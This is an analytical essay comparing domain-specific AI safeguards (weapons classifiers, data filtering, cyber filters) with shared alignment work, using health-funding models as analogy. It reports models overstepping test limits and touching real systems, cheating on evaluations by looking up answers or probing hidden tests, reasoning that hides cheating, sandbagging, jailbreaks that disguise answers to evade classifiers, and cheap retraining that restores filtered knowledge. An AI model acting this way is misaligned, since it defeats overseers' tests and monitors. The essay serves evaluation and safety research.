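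Anthropic's alignment tests before release had not revealed anything this severe. They had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, so a domain test found a shared problem that the general tests had missed. Anthropic then looked outside cybersecurity and found related behaviour. In simulated software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in 59% of runs. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers, though nobody has shown that these failures come from the same disposition.

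### No single root cause

The incidents also provide some good arguments for domain work. Anthropic searched its training data and could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded such reasoning.

The models also failed in different ways. Mythos 5 explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. In replays, Opus 4.7 touched the company's system in 69% of cases. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, while more evidence that the company was real made no difference.

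Anthropic's follow-up tests also give reason to doubt that a single trait explains everything. Anthropic ran eight models through a simulated hacking exercise and the ordinary coding work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape most often in the coding work, in 70% of runs, but took a severely harmful action in only 27% of the hacking runs. Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in the coding work but took a severely harmful action in 33% of the hacking runs. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two tests works out to zero. Eight models is a very small sample, and Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank them finely. But if a single reckless disposition drove both results, the rankings would probably agree at least a little.

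Anthropic also checked which of its existing defences would have stopped the three main incidents.

| Model in the incident | Cyber filters on released models | Filter for dangerous agent actions | Monitor that reads records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would probably have missed it |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have caught it |
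| Internal research model | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have caught it |

The cyber filters are the most domain-specific of these defences and the only ones that would have worked every time. Anthropic built them to stop people from misusing Claude, but they would also have stopped a misaligned model whose users meant no harm. This supports Ngo's point about shared tools, but it also shows that a developer can sometimes block an effect without understanding its cause.

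The filters would have prevented the incidents by preventing the tests, which is why evaluators switch them off. They triggered near the start of each run, apparently because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise, which they would block anyway. Even when Anthropic ran them on the models' actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of the turns, including many from before the model had reached the internet. They are much better at protecting the public from a released model than at protecting anyone from a model under test. They would also do little to stop a model that was just as reckless while handling someone's accounts.

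Reminding the models which systems they were allowed to touch helped, and it required no knowledge of hacking. None of the original instructions had stated these limits. When Anthropic added a reminder just before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents, so a reminder probably has to be repeated to be of much use.

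### What the shared repair cost

There is little evidence on whether changing a disposition is more efficient than dealing with each threat. The best evidence comes from the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic had built some training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and the two scored about the same on the alignment tests of the time. Anthropic released the version trained without the tasks, which employees found much more usable.

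Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 on a wider range of such tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Most of the test scenarios Anthropic describes are again about cybersecurity, so the result doesn't show how much the training would help in other areas, such as fraud.

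The repair appeared to make the model less usable, and Anthropic had worried that the training tasks made it lazy. It no longer thinks the tasks were particularly to blame. If that is right, the repair did much less harm to usability than it appeared to when Anthropic turned it down. But Anthropic doesn't say how much the training tasks or the cyber filters cost to build, so nobody outside the company can compare those costs.

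The comparison also depends on how much of the danger a shared repair removes. If it removes half the danger in each of four equally dangerous domains, and a domain repair removes all the danger in one, the shared repair removes twice as much danger as a domain repair. It is then the better choice only if it takes less than twice the resources. Results from Anthropic's newer models suggest that "half" is not too pessimistic. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of the simulated hacking runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but a rate of about one third is still far too high to justify removing the cyber filters.

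So even a cheap way to change C would not settle which work should come first, partly because "first" can mean getting more of the budget or being done earlier. A developer could reasonably spend most of its money on the disposition, where one success may help in several domains, and still install the cyber filter before releasing the model.

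## Measurable results and what they hide

Another advantage of a cyber filter over work on a model's disposition is that its owner can soon find out whether it works. A team can send the same thousand requests to a model with the filter on and then off, and count the dangerous answers each time. If the count barely changes, the funder knows which team is responsible. A funder who pays for more honest models may wait years without learning whether the money made a difference, and the researchers can always say that the benefits are too widespread to count.

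The accountability argument for domain work is that safety work should have a named owner, a defined harm, and a number that outsiders can watch fall. Health donors have long liked the same things. *Assessing the health benefits of development interventions* describes vertical programmes as "ultimately easier to fund, deliver and evaluate", and warns that this leads donors to favour technical fixes with clearly measurable outcomes.

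A measure of progress is useful only if it tracks the harm it is meant to help reduce. Smallpox vaccinators could raise their totals by revaccinating the same schoolchildren, which did nothing to stop smallpox. Developers of AI safeguards now publish some impressive numbers, but the usefulness of each depends on what it measures.

### Filters against weapons requests

The most detailed published results for a domain safeguard come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and forbid. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. They then used Claude to generate many example requests and answers, translated some of them, and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained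 two classifiers on this data, one for users' messages and one for the model's answers.

Anthropic invited outside testers to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%, and added 23.7% to the cost of computing.

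In a public demonstration that February, 339 people tried over a week to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood the attacks for five days, but by the end four participants had answers to all eight, one of them through a universal jailbreak.

The successor system came out in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attackers had been getting past the old one by having the model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answers. The new classifier checks the request and the answer together. To limit the extra computation, a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones on for a closer look. Testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. Perez and Sharma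 (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. The extra computation fell to about 1%, and in a month of real use the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

That much progress in a year is a good argument for having a target, but a weaker one for organizing by domain, because little besides the constitution is specific to weapons. A robustness team could have built the same system and applied it to fraud.

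None of these numbers is a count of harm prevented. That would depend on something like this:

harm prevented = serious attempts × share where the model's help would be decisive × share the filter stops × share who find no substitute

The tests measure only the third term, and they measure it imperfectly because a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, fifty attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because attempts are not independent and a company can ban a user who keeps setting off the filter. Still, the calculation helps explain why Anthropic focuses so much on universal jailbreaks. Somebody making a weapon needs answers to many questions, so a method that works on all of them is much more dangerous than a single chance success.

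Other features of the tests made the filters look worse than they probably are. In the public demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether they had extracted a good enough answer. A real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally fix a weakness once it noticed one. Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. One jailbreaking approach cut its score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32%.

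However, finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it depends on who has been looking. Thousands of hours of human effort may not reveal much about what an automated search can find. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published the new system, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

The last term in the equation may matter most. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared how often models refuse dangerous biological questions. The most cautious models refused almost all of them, but even the most cautious open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead in capability, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed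 models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are free. A filter could therefore work exactly as its owner promised while most of the people it turned away used other models. It would still gain some time and stop anyone who did not know about the alternatives or could not run them.

### Taking the knowledge out of a model

Filters do not protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can leave them out. Its developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data and hope the model never learns it.

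The effect of removing material from training data can be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer takes out cyberattack material, and this lowers the new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. The new score is still far above the 30% that the developer's previous model scored.

The removal works a little when the new model is compared with the same model trained on everything: it lowers the score by 10 points, a sixth of what the new model would otherwise have gained over the old one. But the score is still more than double the previous model's, and that is the right comparison for judging whether hackers now have a better tool. Whoever is responsible for this number could truthfully report a success in a year when the danger grew a great deal.

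Such a score also leaves out whether the model is willing to help. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was well behind the leading American models in offensive cyber work, but helped to develop exploits without objecting. A hacker may find a somewhat weaker model that always agrees more useful than a stronger one that usually refuses.

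Anyone who has an open-weight model and the missing material can also try to train the knowledge back in. The best evidence on how hard that might be comes from biology, in the study that AISI researchers published in October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), that learn about proteins by guessing hidden parts of their sequences. Some models learned from a standard collection of proteins, and others from the same collection without the viral ones.

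In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and their rankings were compared with laboratory results, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement. Filtering mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, as a developer would want. In the largest model, it lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and hardly changed it for other proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on the rest.

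The average hides a lot of variation, though. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, where the correlation fell by 0.342. In the family that includes influenza, it fell by 0.018, so the overall figure would be almost useless to an official who cared mainly about influenza.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Performance on the two main tests recovered almost completely, and this took less than $80 of computing for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. The $80 excludes the cost of finding the data, but most data of this kind is public. They trained only one model of each type, so the differences between sizes are less certain. They also say that they measured capability with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Nobody has yet built a benchmark that connects the two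 for models like these.

The same safeguard can look strong when measured in training steps and weak when measured in dollars. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered biological material from the training data of language models and found that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). That is far more than safeguards added after training usually withstand. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that the computing for such an attack would cost less than $100 if the attacker had a suitable dataset and knew how to use it.

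Percentages also need careful reading. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed weapons-related material from pretraining data at Anthropic and reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance. If guessing would score 25% and the unfiltered model scored 40%, cutting that 15-point margin by 33% would lower the score to 35%. The effect is real, but most people who read "33%" will imagine a larger one.

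Readers can check all these studies, which is not true of much work on alignment. The studies show that a team changed what a model can do, or what it will say, under test conditions. The conclusion that these changes will lead to fewer attacks still rests mostly on judgment.

### Do trials favour vertical programmes?

Alexander Stoljar Gold thinks that global health has let this kind of measurability distort its priorities. Donors put great weight on estimates of cost-effectiveness, which often use data from randomized trials because trials are the best way to establish causation. Vertical programmes are much easier to randomize. A researcher can give bed nets to fifty villages and compare them with fifty others, but cannot easily run a trial of improvements to a national health ministry. The estimates therefore cover mostly vertical programmes, which contributes to the underfunding of other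 programmes.

The argument so far shows only that donors lack information. To show that they are making a mistake, Gold also needs the premise that horizontal programmes can be highly cost-effective. A sceptic can accept everything else and reply that the unmeasured benefits may not exist.

Nick Laing, who works with a network of health centres, comes close to this reply in *The Best Health Systems Strengthening Interventions barely qualify as HSS*, a response to a report by the research organization Rethink Priorities. Laing complains that many advocates of health systems strengthening think their programmes are inherently better and so need no testing. Laing thinks researchers could test most of these programmes in randomized trials, assigning financing or supply reforms by district and new services by clinic. To show what can happen without good tests, Laing says that a contractor spent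 $10 billion of American aid trying to improve medical supply chains and achieved very little.

Rethink Priorities answered that its favoured measures, such as guidelines for treating sick children, had ranked highest because they had the most usable evidence. Broader reforms might do more good, but nobody had evaluated them well enough to tell. Rethink Priorities was describing Gold's bias in its own ranking.

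They also explain why such trials are rare. Reforms often arrive several at a time and take years to work. The government that runs a trial bears the cost, while other countries get most of the benefit from what is learned. In Ethiopia, officials preferred to introduce reforms quickly and evenly instead of making some districts wait. When researchers do evaluate a reform, they may measure too little, such as by recording that drug prices fell but not whether clinics still ran out of drugs. Laing thought this last problem could easily be solved by randomizing by district and counting the shortages for a year or two.

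Gold seems right about the bias, and Laing seems right that a bias in the evidence is not evidence of a benefit. The trials in the Cochrane review partly support both, since researchers managed to randomize clinics but found that the use of services increased more than health improved. A donor who has no measurement should probably be uncertain about a programme rather than assume that it does nothing, and the measurement may well be worth paying for. Elisabeth Paul is more pessimistic about donors' motives, and argues that disease-by-disease priorities persist because they are "more politically tractable in a system that values countable outputs".

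Randomizing is a smaller problem in AI, because a developer can train two copies of a model that differ in a single repair, as Anthropic did with the impossible tasks for Mythos 5. Nobody can do that with a country. It is harder to decide what to measure afterwards. A weapons filter has an obvious outcome, but a repair to a model's honesty could show up in many places, or only in places nobody thought to check. A funder who insists on clear numbers may therefore favour domain work in AI too, though for a slightly different reason.

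### When a model cheats on the test

A domain team's test results can be unreliable because of a fault that has nothing to do with the domain. In a cyber evaluation, a model is usually supposed to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system, by hacking within certain limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined how often models went outside those limits, for example by looking up the solution online or attacking the software that ran the test.

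All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the highest rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6% and GPT-5.5 at 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the records may have missed some cases.

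Asking the models did not help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning was not reliable either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of anything forbidden in 40% of cases. AISI staff therefore read through the records by hand before publishing any result about capabilities. To the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. But this review takes time that an evaluator with a few days before a release may not have.

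METR (2026), an independent organization that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

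| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that estimate's upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

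METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The conclusion may well be correct, but it depends partly on the developer's own numbers, and an outside test is supposed to spare the public from relying on those.

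Counting cheating as failure makes sense in ordinary programming, where a customer wants the work done properly, but it works less well in a hacking test. A model that breaks into the evaluation software has failed the exercise, but it has also shown some hacking skill. During one AISI test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. If a cyber team scored this as a zero, it would be treating a failure to follow the rules as a lack of skill.

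More cyber specialists would not solve this. They can write harder challenges, but a model that tends to cheat will still tend to cheat on them. The same tendency would presumably affect a biology test that a model could pass by looking up the answers, so every domain team would benefit from a fix that none of them is responsible for making.

### Measuring shared work

Researchers working on shared core problems have also had trouble with measurement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether benchmarks that claimed to measure safety were measuring something else. For each of many models, it combined results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated very closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.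 A developer could therefore improve its TruthfulQA result by building a smarter model, and then describe this as progress on safety.

The finding meant that a funder should not pay a safety team for benchmark gains that would have happened anyway. Those benchmarks could still be useful, since a model that knows more may mislead people less. Tests of hazardous knowledge had the opposite problem, because more capable models tended to look more dangerous on them whatever their developers did about safety.

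Researchers have since moved towards counting particular kinds of bad behaviour, often while a model is working as an agent. AISI's cheating study is an example, and it does fairly well by the 2024 standard. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. Five models are too few to rule out a relationship, but GPT-5.4 cheated more often than either of its successors, so the cheating rate is evidently not just another capability score. AISI thinks the rate depends a good deal on how developers train their models, in which case a safety team could change it.

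Researchers also still use public benchmarks, now with better checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude work on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. For each kind, Claude devised training methods and data to improve a model's results on several benchmarks at once. The researchers then tested the model on a benchmark not used in the training and checked that it had kept its general capability. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to the unseen benchmarks.

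This design is much better than reporting one score that rises with every new model. It still leaves a gap between a benchmark for deception and deception in real use. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and its tests before releasing Mythos 5 gave little warning of what the model would do in the cyber incidents of July 2026.

Measured misbehaviour may also fall because the model has learned to hide it, a problem that hardly arises with a weapons filter. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR says it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to evade detection. A smallpox programme with weak reporting could also have undercounted cases, but the virus could not change its behaviour in response to the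 surveys.

A team that says it can reduce cheating should test the claim by training two copies of a model that differ only in the fix, since a comparison with last year's model would also reflect everything else that had changed. People outside the team should then run both copies through tests the team has not seen, in cybersecurity, biology and ordinary office work. If cheating falls from 12 runs in 100 to 4 in the cybersecurity tests and stays at 12 in the others, the team deserves credit for a useful cybersecurity fix but has not yet solved a shared problem. The results should also include both copies' scores on ordinary tasks, because a model that gives up easily will not cheat much.

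The evaluators would also have to measure how much cheating their monitor catches. If it catches 80% of cheating by the original model but only 40% by the repaired one, the recorded rate will halve even if the true rate has not changed. They could check for this by collecting known examples of cheating by each model and counting how many the monitor flags. AISI did something similar in its study, using cheating that staff had identified by hand. In December 2025, AISI also published an "auditing game" that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Such exercises cannot guarantee that a monitor will catch a fault nobody has thought of, but they make evaluators less likely to conclude that a model is behaving well just because the monitor flags little.

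Finally, somebody should repeat the tests after further training and on the next model. The protein study would have looked like a clear success if it had stopped before the fine-tuning.

Work on evaluation itself needs a different measure, because better tests do not make any model behave better. One possible measure is how far a result moves when evaluators make different but defensible choices. For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only how cheating was treated moved the estimate from about 11 hours to more than 270. If a team redesigned the tasks so that the estimates ranged only from 11 to 15 hours, a funder could see the improvement, provided that the team had not narrowed the range by dropping the difficult tasks.

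All this is more demanding than testing a filter, and the division of work is awkward. The cyber and biology teams would have to write the unseen tests, keep them secret and replace them when they leaked, mostly to produce a result that another team would report.

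## Duplication and how much to spend on shared capacity

If the cyber and biology teams each build their own testing software and secure their own computers, their funder pays for much of the same work twice. The funder could instead pay once for software and security that both teams can use, but it would have to decide how much of the budget to spend on them and whether some of the duplication is worth keeping.

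### Dividing the budget

Health donors make a similar decision when they divide money between disease projects and the health system that delivers them. Morton, Thomas and Smith (2016), in *Decision rules for allocation of finances to health systems strengthening*, built a model of it. They assume that a weak health system dilutes the benefits of every project, as when a donor buys malaria drugs and the health ministry can't deliver them before they expire. In the simplest version, the donor tries to maximize

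y^γ · Σ vᵢxᵢ

while keeping to the budget:

y + Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ b

The symbols mean the following:

- b is the total budget.
- y is the amount the donor spends on the shared system.
- cᵢ is the cost of carrying out project i in full.
- vᵢ is the benefit of project i in full, such as the number of infections it averts.
- xᵢ is the fraction of project i that the donor pays for, from 0 to 1.
- Σ means the sum over all the projects.
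- γ (gamma) sets how fast the returns to shared spending diminish. If γ is 0.5, y^γ is the square root of y, so the donor has to quadruple shared spending to double the benefit of every project.

Suppose that every project gives the same benefit r per unit of money and could absorb the whole budget. The total benefit is then r · y^γ · (b − y). Moving a little more money into the shared system raises the multiplier but leaves less for the projects. At the best value of y, the gain and the loss are equal:

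γ · y^(γ−1) · (b − y) = y^γ

Dividing both sides by y^(γ−1) gives γ(b − y) = y, so the best share for the system is

y / b = γ / (1 + γ)

When γ is 0.5, this comes to one third. If a donor has 12 units of money and r is 1, spending 4 on the system and 8 on projects gives √4 × 8 = 16, while spending 1 and 11 gives only 11. Splits close to the best one do almost as well, since 3 and 9, or 5 and 7, each give more than 15.5.

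Donors actually spend far less than a third on health systems. *How can we evaluate the cost-effectiveness of health system strengthening?* (Hauck, Morton and colleagues, 2019) reports that health systems received 7.3% of development aid for health in 2015, or $2.7 billion, while HIV received $10.8 billion. In the simplest version of the model, 7.3% would be the right share only if γ were about 0.08. This doesn't prove that donors spend too little, because governments pay for health systems too. Laing argues in *The Best Health Systems Strengthening Interventions barely qualify as HSS* that health system strengthening isn't neglected, since people have been calling for it loudly for over 30 years.

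### When good projects run out

Real projects differ in quality, and a donor can fund only a limited amount of each. Morton and colleagues illustrate this with nine HIV prevention projects, using data from Chad. The last column below applies their model to a donor with $2 million and sets γ to 0.5.

| Project | Full cost | Infections averted | Averted per $1,000 | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
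| 1. Peer education, sex workers | $39,575 | 2,473 | 62.5 | 100% |
| 2. Safe blood transfusion | $50,000 | 595 | 11.9 | 100% |
| 3. Peer education, young people | $423,500 | 799 | 1.9 | 100% |
| 4. Mass media and condom marketing | $1,300,000 | 2,434 | 1.9 | 23% |
| 5. Peer education, high-risk men | $500,000 | 862 | 1.7 | 0% |
| 6. The drug AZT for pregnant women | $300,000 | 319 | 1.1 | 0% |
| 7. Voluntary counselling and testing | $310,000 | 261 | 0.8 | 0% |
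| 8. Advice on breastfeeding | $150,000 | 62 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 9. Treating sexually transmitted infections | $560,000 | 204 | 0.4 | 0% |

The other $1.18 million, or 59% of the budget, goes to the health system. That is far more than a third because the good projects run out. The first two avert more than 3,000 infections for less than $90,000, but the donor can't buy any more of them. Improving them is then worth more than funding all of project 4.

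The first three projects cost $513,075 and avert 3,867 infections. At project 4's price of about $534 per infection, averting that many would have cost $2.07 million. The donor is therefore in the same position as someone who has $3.55 million and can fund only projects as good as project 4. A third of that is $1.18 million.

In Morton and colleagues' own example of a budget of about $2.8 million, the donor spends $1.46 million on the system and funds 65% of project 4. Compared with the $2 million case, a third of the extra money goes to the system and the rest to project 4. So the one-third rule still holds for additional money, as long as a project can absorb the rest.

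They also show that the best plan can change abruptly as a budget grows. In one version, HIV, tuberculosis and malaria each have their own delivery system. With illustrative numbers, a donor should spend everything on malaria until the budget reaches about $20 million, then move some of the money to HIV, because the donor can then afford an HIV organization large enough to make a difference. A small funder should therefore be wary of copying a large funder's proportions.

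### Whether the model fits AI

Morton and colleagues knew of no estimates of γ, so they arbitrarily set it to 0.5 in their model. With a $2 million budget and no cap on system spending, the model puts 36% of the budget into the system if γ is 0.25 and 76% if γ is 0.75. But a donor who guesses wrong loses little of the possible benefit. If γ is really 0.5, planning for 0.25 loses about 7% of it, and planning for 0.75 loses about 3%.

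Whether the benefits multiply matters much more. In the model, system spending and projects each achieve nothing without the other. Testing infrastructure for AI comes fairly close to this. A hacking test is not very informative if the AI can cheat on it unnoticed, and a secure test environment is useless if nobody runs tests in it. Alignment is different, because a less reckless AI does less harm even without domain teams. At least part of alignment's benefit therefore adds to the benefit of domain work instead of multiplying it.

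If the benefits of shared work and projects add rather than multiply, there is little reason to balance spending between them. Suppose the funder with 12 units gets √y from spending y on shared work, plus 1 for each unit it spends on projects. The total, √y + (12 − y), is highest at 12.25, when y is 0.25. The earlier split of 4 and 8 gives 10. If shared work were four times as productive, the best amount would again be 4, but it would stay at 4 if the budget doubled to 24, whereas it would rise to 8 if benefits multiplied. When benefits add, the funder should keep paying for alignment until the next unit of money would do more good elsewhere.

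Benefits can also overlap. If a filter stops 90% of harmful actions in one domain and a repair to the model's disposition prevents half of them, the repair alone stops 50% of harmful actions but adds only 5 percentage points once the filter is in place. The repair may be worth much more in domains that have no filter.

The model also assumes that shared spending helps every project equally. In *Evaluating the Cost-effectiveness of Health System Strengthening*, Smith (2020), who helped create this formulation, calls it "particularly naïve". For example, a more secure test environment would greatly help a team whose agents attack simulated networks, but would hardly help one that watches volunteers do laboratory work.

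### A test of the idea in Malawi

Mangal, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *System-wide investments generate health and enhance HIV, TB and malaria control*, have since tried to measure the value of system spending directly. They simulated patients, health workers and medical supplies in Malawi from 2025 to 2035, and compared three plans with leaving everything at its 2024 level by counting the healthy years of life lost to illness and early death.

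| Plan | Extra cost | Reduction in healthy years lost | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| More health workers and supplies | $367 million | 11.4% | $26.1 |
| Larger HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes | $706 million | 5.0% | $5.4 |
| Both | $1,076 million | 15.0% | $11.7 |

The benefits of the two kinds of spending seem to roughly add, with some overlap. The combined plan's benefit was 15.0%, compared with 16.4% for the other two plans added together (11.4% plus 5.0%). That difference is small, and there were only five runs of each plan. Mangal and colleagues call the two kinds of spending synergistic because the combined plan does three times as much good as the disease programmes alone, but if the benefits multiplied, the combined plan should do better than the sum of the other two.

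The components of each plan also differ widely, which the totals don't show. Bringing supplies everywhere up to the level of well-stocked facilities achieved most of the system plan's benefit for only $26 million, while the tuberculosis programme had almost no net cost. Mangal and colleagues compared all 31 combinations of five components and found that the best order was to fund the tuberculosis programme first, then supplies, then health workers, then the malaria programme. A funder who had decided in advance to start with the system would have been wrong not to put the tuberculosis programme first.

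The figure for supplies is probably too favourable, because it includes the cost of extra stock and some transport but not the storage, logistics or management needed to get the stock onto shelves. Laing's example of $10 billion spent on supply chains with very little result is a reason to worry about this omission. However, when Mangal and colleagues added a 138% overhead to every plan, the return per dollar fell to $10.4 for the system plan and $1.7 for the disease programmes, so the order stayed the same.

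The estimates have also changed a lot. In the 2025 preprint, *System-Wide Investments Enhance HIV, TB and Malaria Control in Malawi*, the combined plan returned 25% more per dollar than the disease programmes. In the published version it returned more than twice as much. The Global Fund has already used the same simulation to value spending on health workers when making its case for new contributions.

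### Fixed costs and scarce staff

Hauck and colleagues extend the original model to two situations that seem closer to what AI teams face, and illustrate both with invented numbers.

In one example, a country is considering a refrigerated supply chain that costs $11 million a year. It will pay up to $200 for each year of healthy life gained. The supply chain would cost $213 per healthy year if used only for HIV test kits, and $276 if used only for a drug that prevents bleeding after childbirth, so two separate programmes would each reject it. If they shared it, the cost would fall to $155. A secure environment for testing AI agents could easily be in the same position, too expensive for the cyber team or the autonomy team alone but worth buying if they share it.

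In the other, nurses treat 8,500 patients for drug-resistant tuberculosis. When the clinic asks the same nurses to treat heart disease too, they have time for only 5,500 tuberculosis patients and treat them less well, so the total benefit barely rises, from 51,000 healthy years to 52,000. Spending another $2 million on nurses lets the clinic treat everyone properly and raises the total to 81,000. AI evaluation is also short of staff. AISI's staff read test records by hand to look for cheating, and a new set of biology tests would not help much if it took them away from the cyber records.

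Evidence that sharing saves money is weaker than one might expect. Hauck and colleagues report that most studies of hospitals and health centres in poorer countries find little or no saving from providing services together, and some find that it costs more. They think this is because sharing saves money only when the facility has spare capacity. Newly created services have done better. For example, a seven-day mobile campaign against HIV, malaria and diarrhoea saved money.

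### Building the same tools again and again

Software avoids much of the capacity problem because a second team can use a copy without taking it from the first. Yet AI evaluators have duplicated a lot of software. AISI says the infrastructure behind evaluations is "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation". To run evaluations, researchers need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to control and record their calls to AI companies' models, and computers that can host large models.

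AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 for anyone to use and modify. Inspect runs a test on a model, scores the results and keeps detailed records. More than 240 people have contributed to it, and METR has built its own evaluation platform on top of it. AISI has since published an "Engineering Playbook" on the surrounding infrastructure, with code for some parts.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, already had its own software but switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it mentions some problems during the trial but says it expected Inspect to add features, such as secure environments for agents, "which would take us months to build ourselves". The duplication was clearly wasteful, since Apollo's own software did the same job as Inspect and nobody learned anything extra from having both.

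The tests are also partly shared. Inspect has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests, which Manifund's *Inspect Evals* says would otherwise require "unmaintained research code". AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and METR all use the collection. But much of the work on dangerous capabilities remains separate. AISI has its own hacking tests, and Anthropic has run separate cyber evaluations since February 2025, starting with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges.

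Some of this duplication is useful. When two teams write different tests of the same ability, matching results are more believable, and conflicting results show that at least one team has something to fix. Public tests are also easier to cheat on, because a model may find the solutions online. It therefore makes sense to share the software that runs the tests but keep some of the tests separate and secret.

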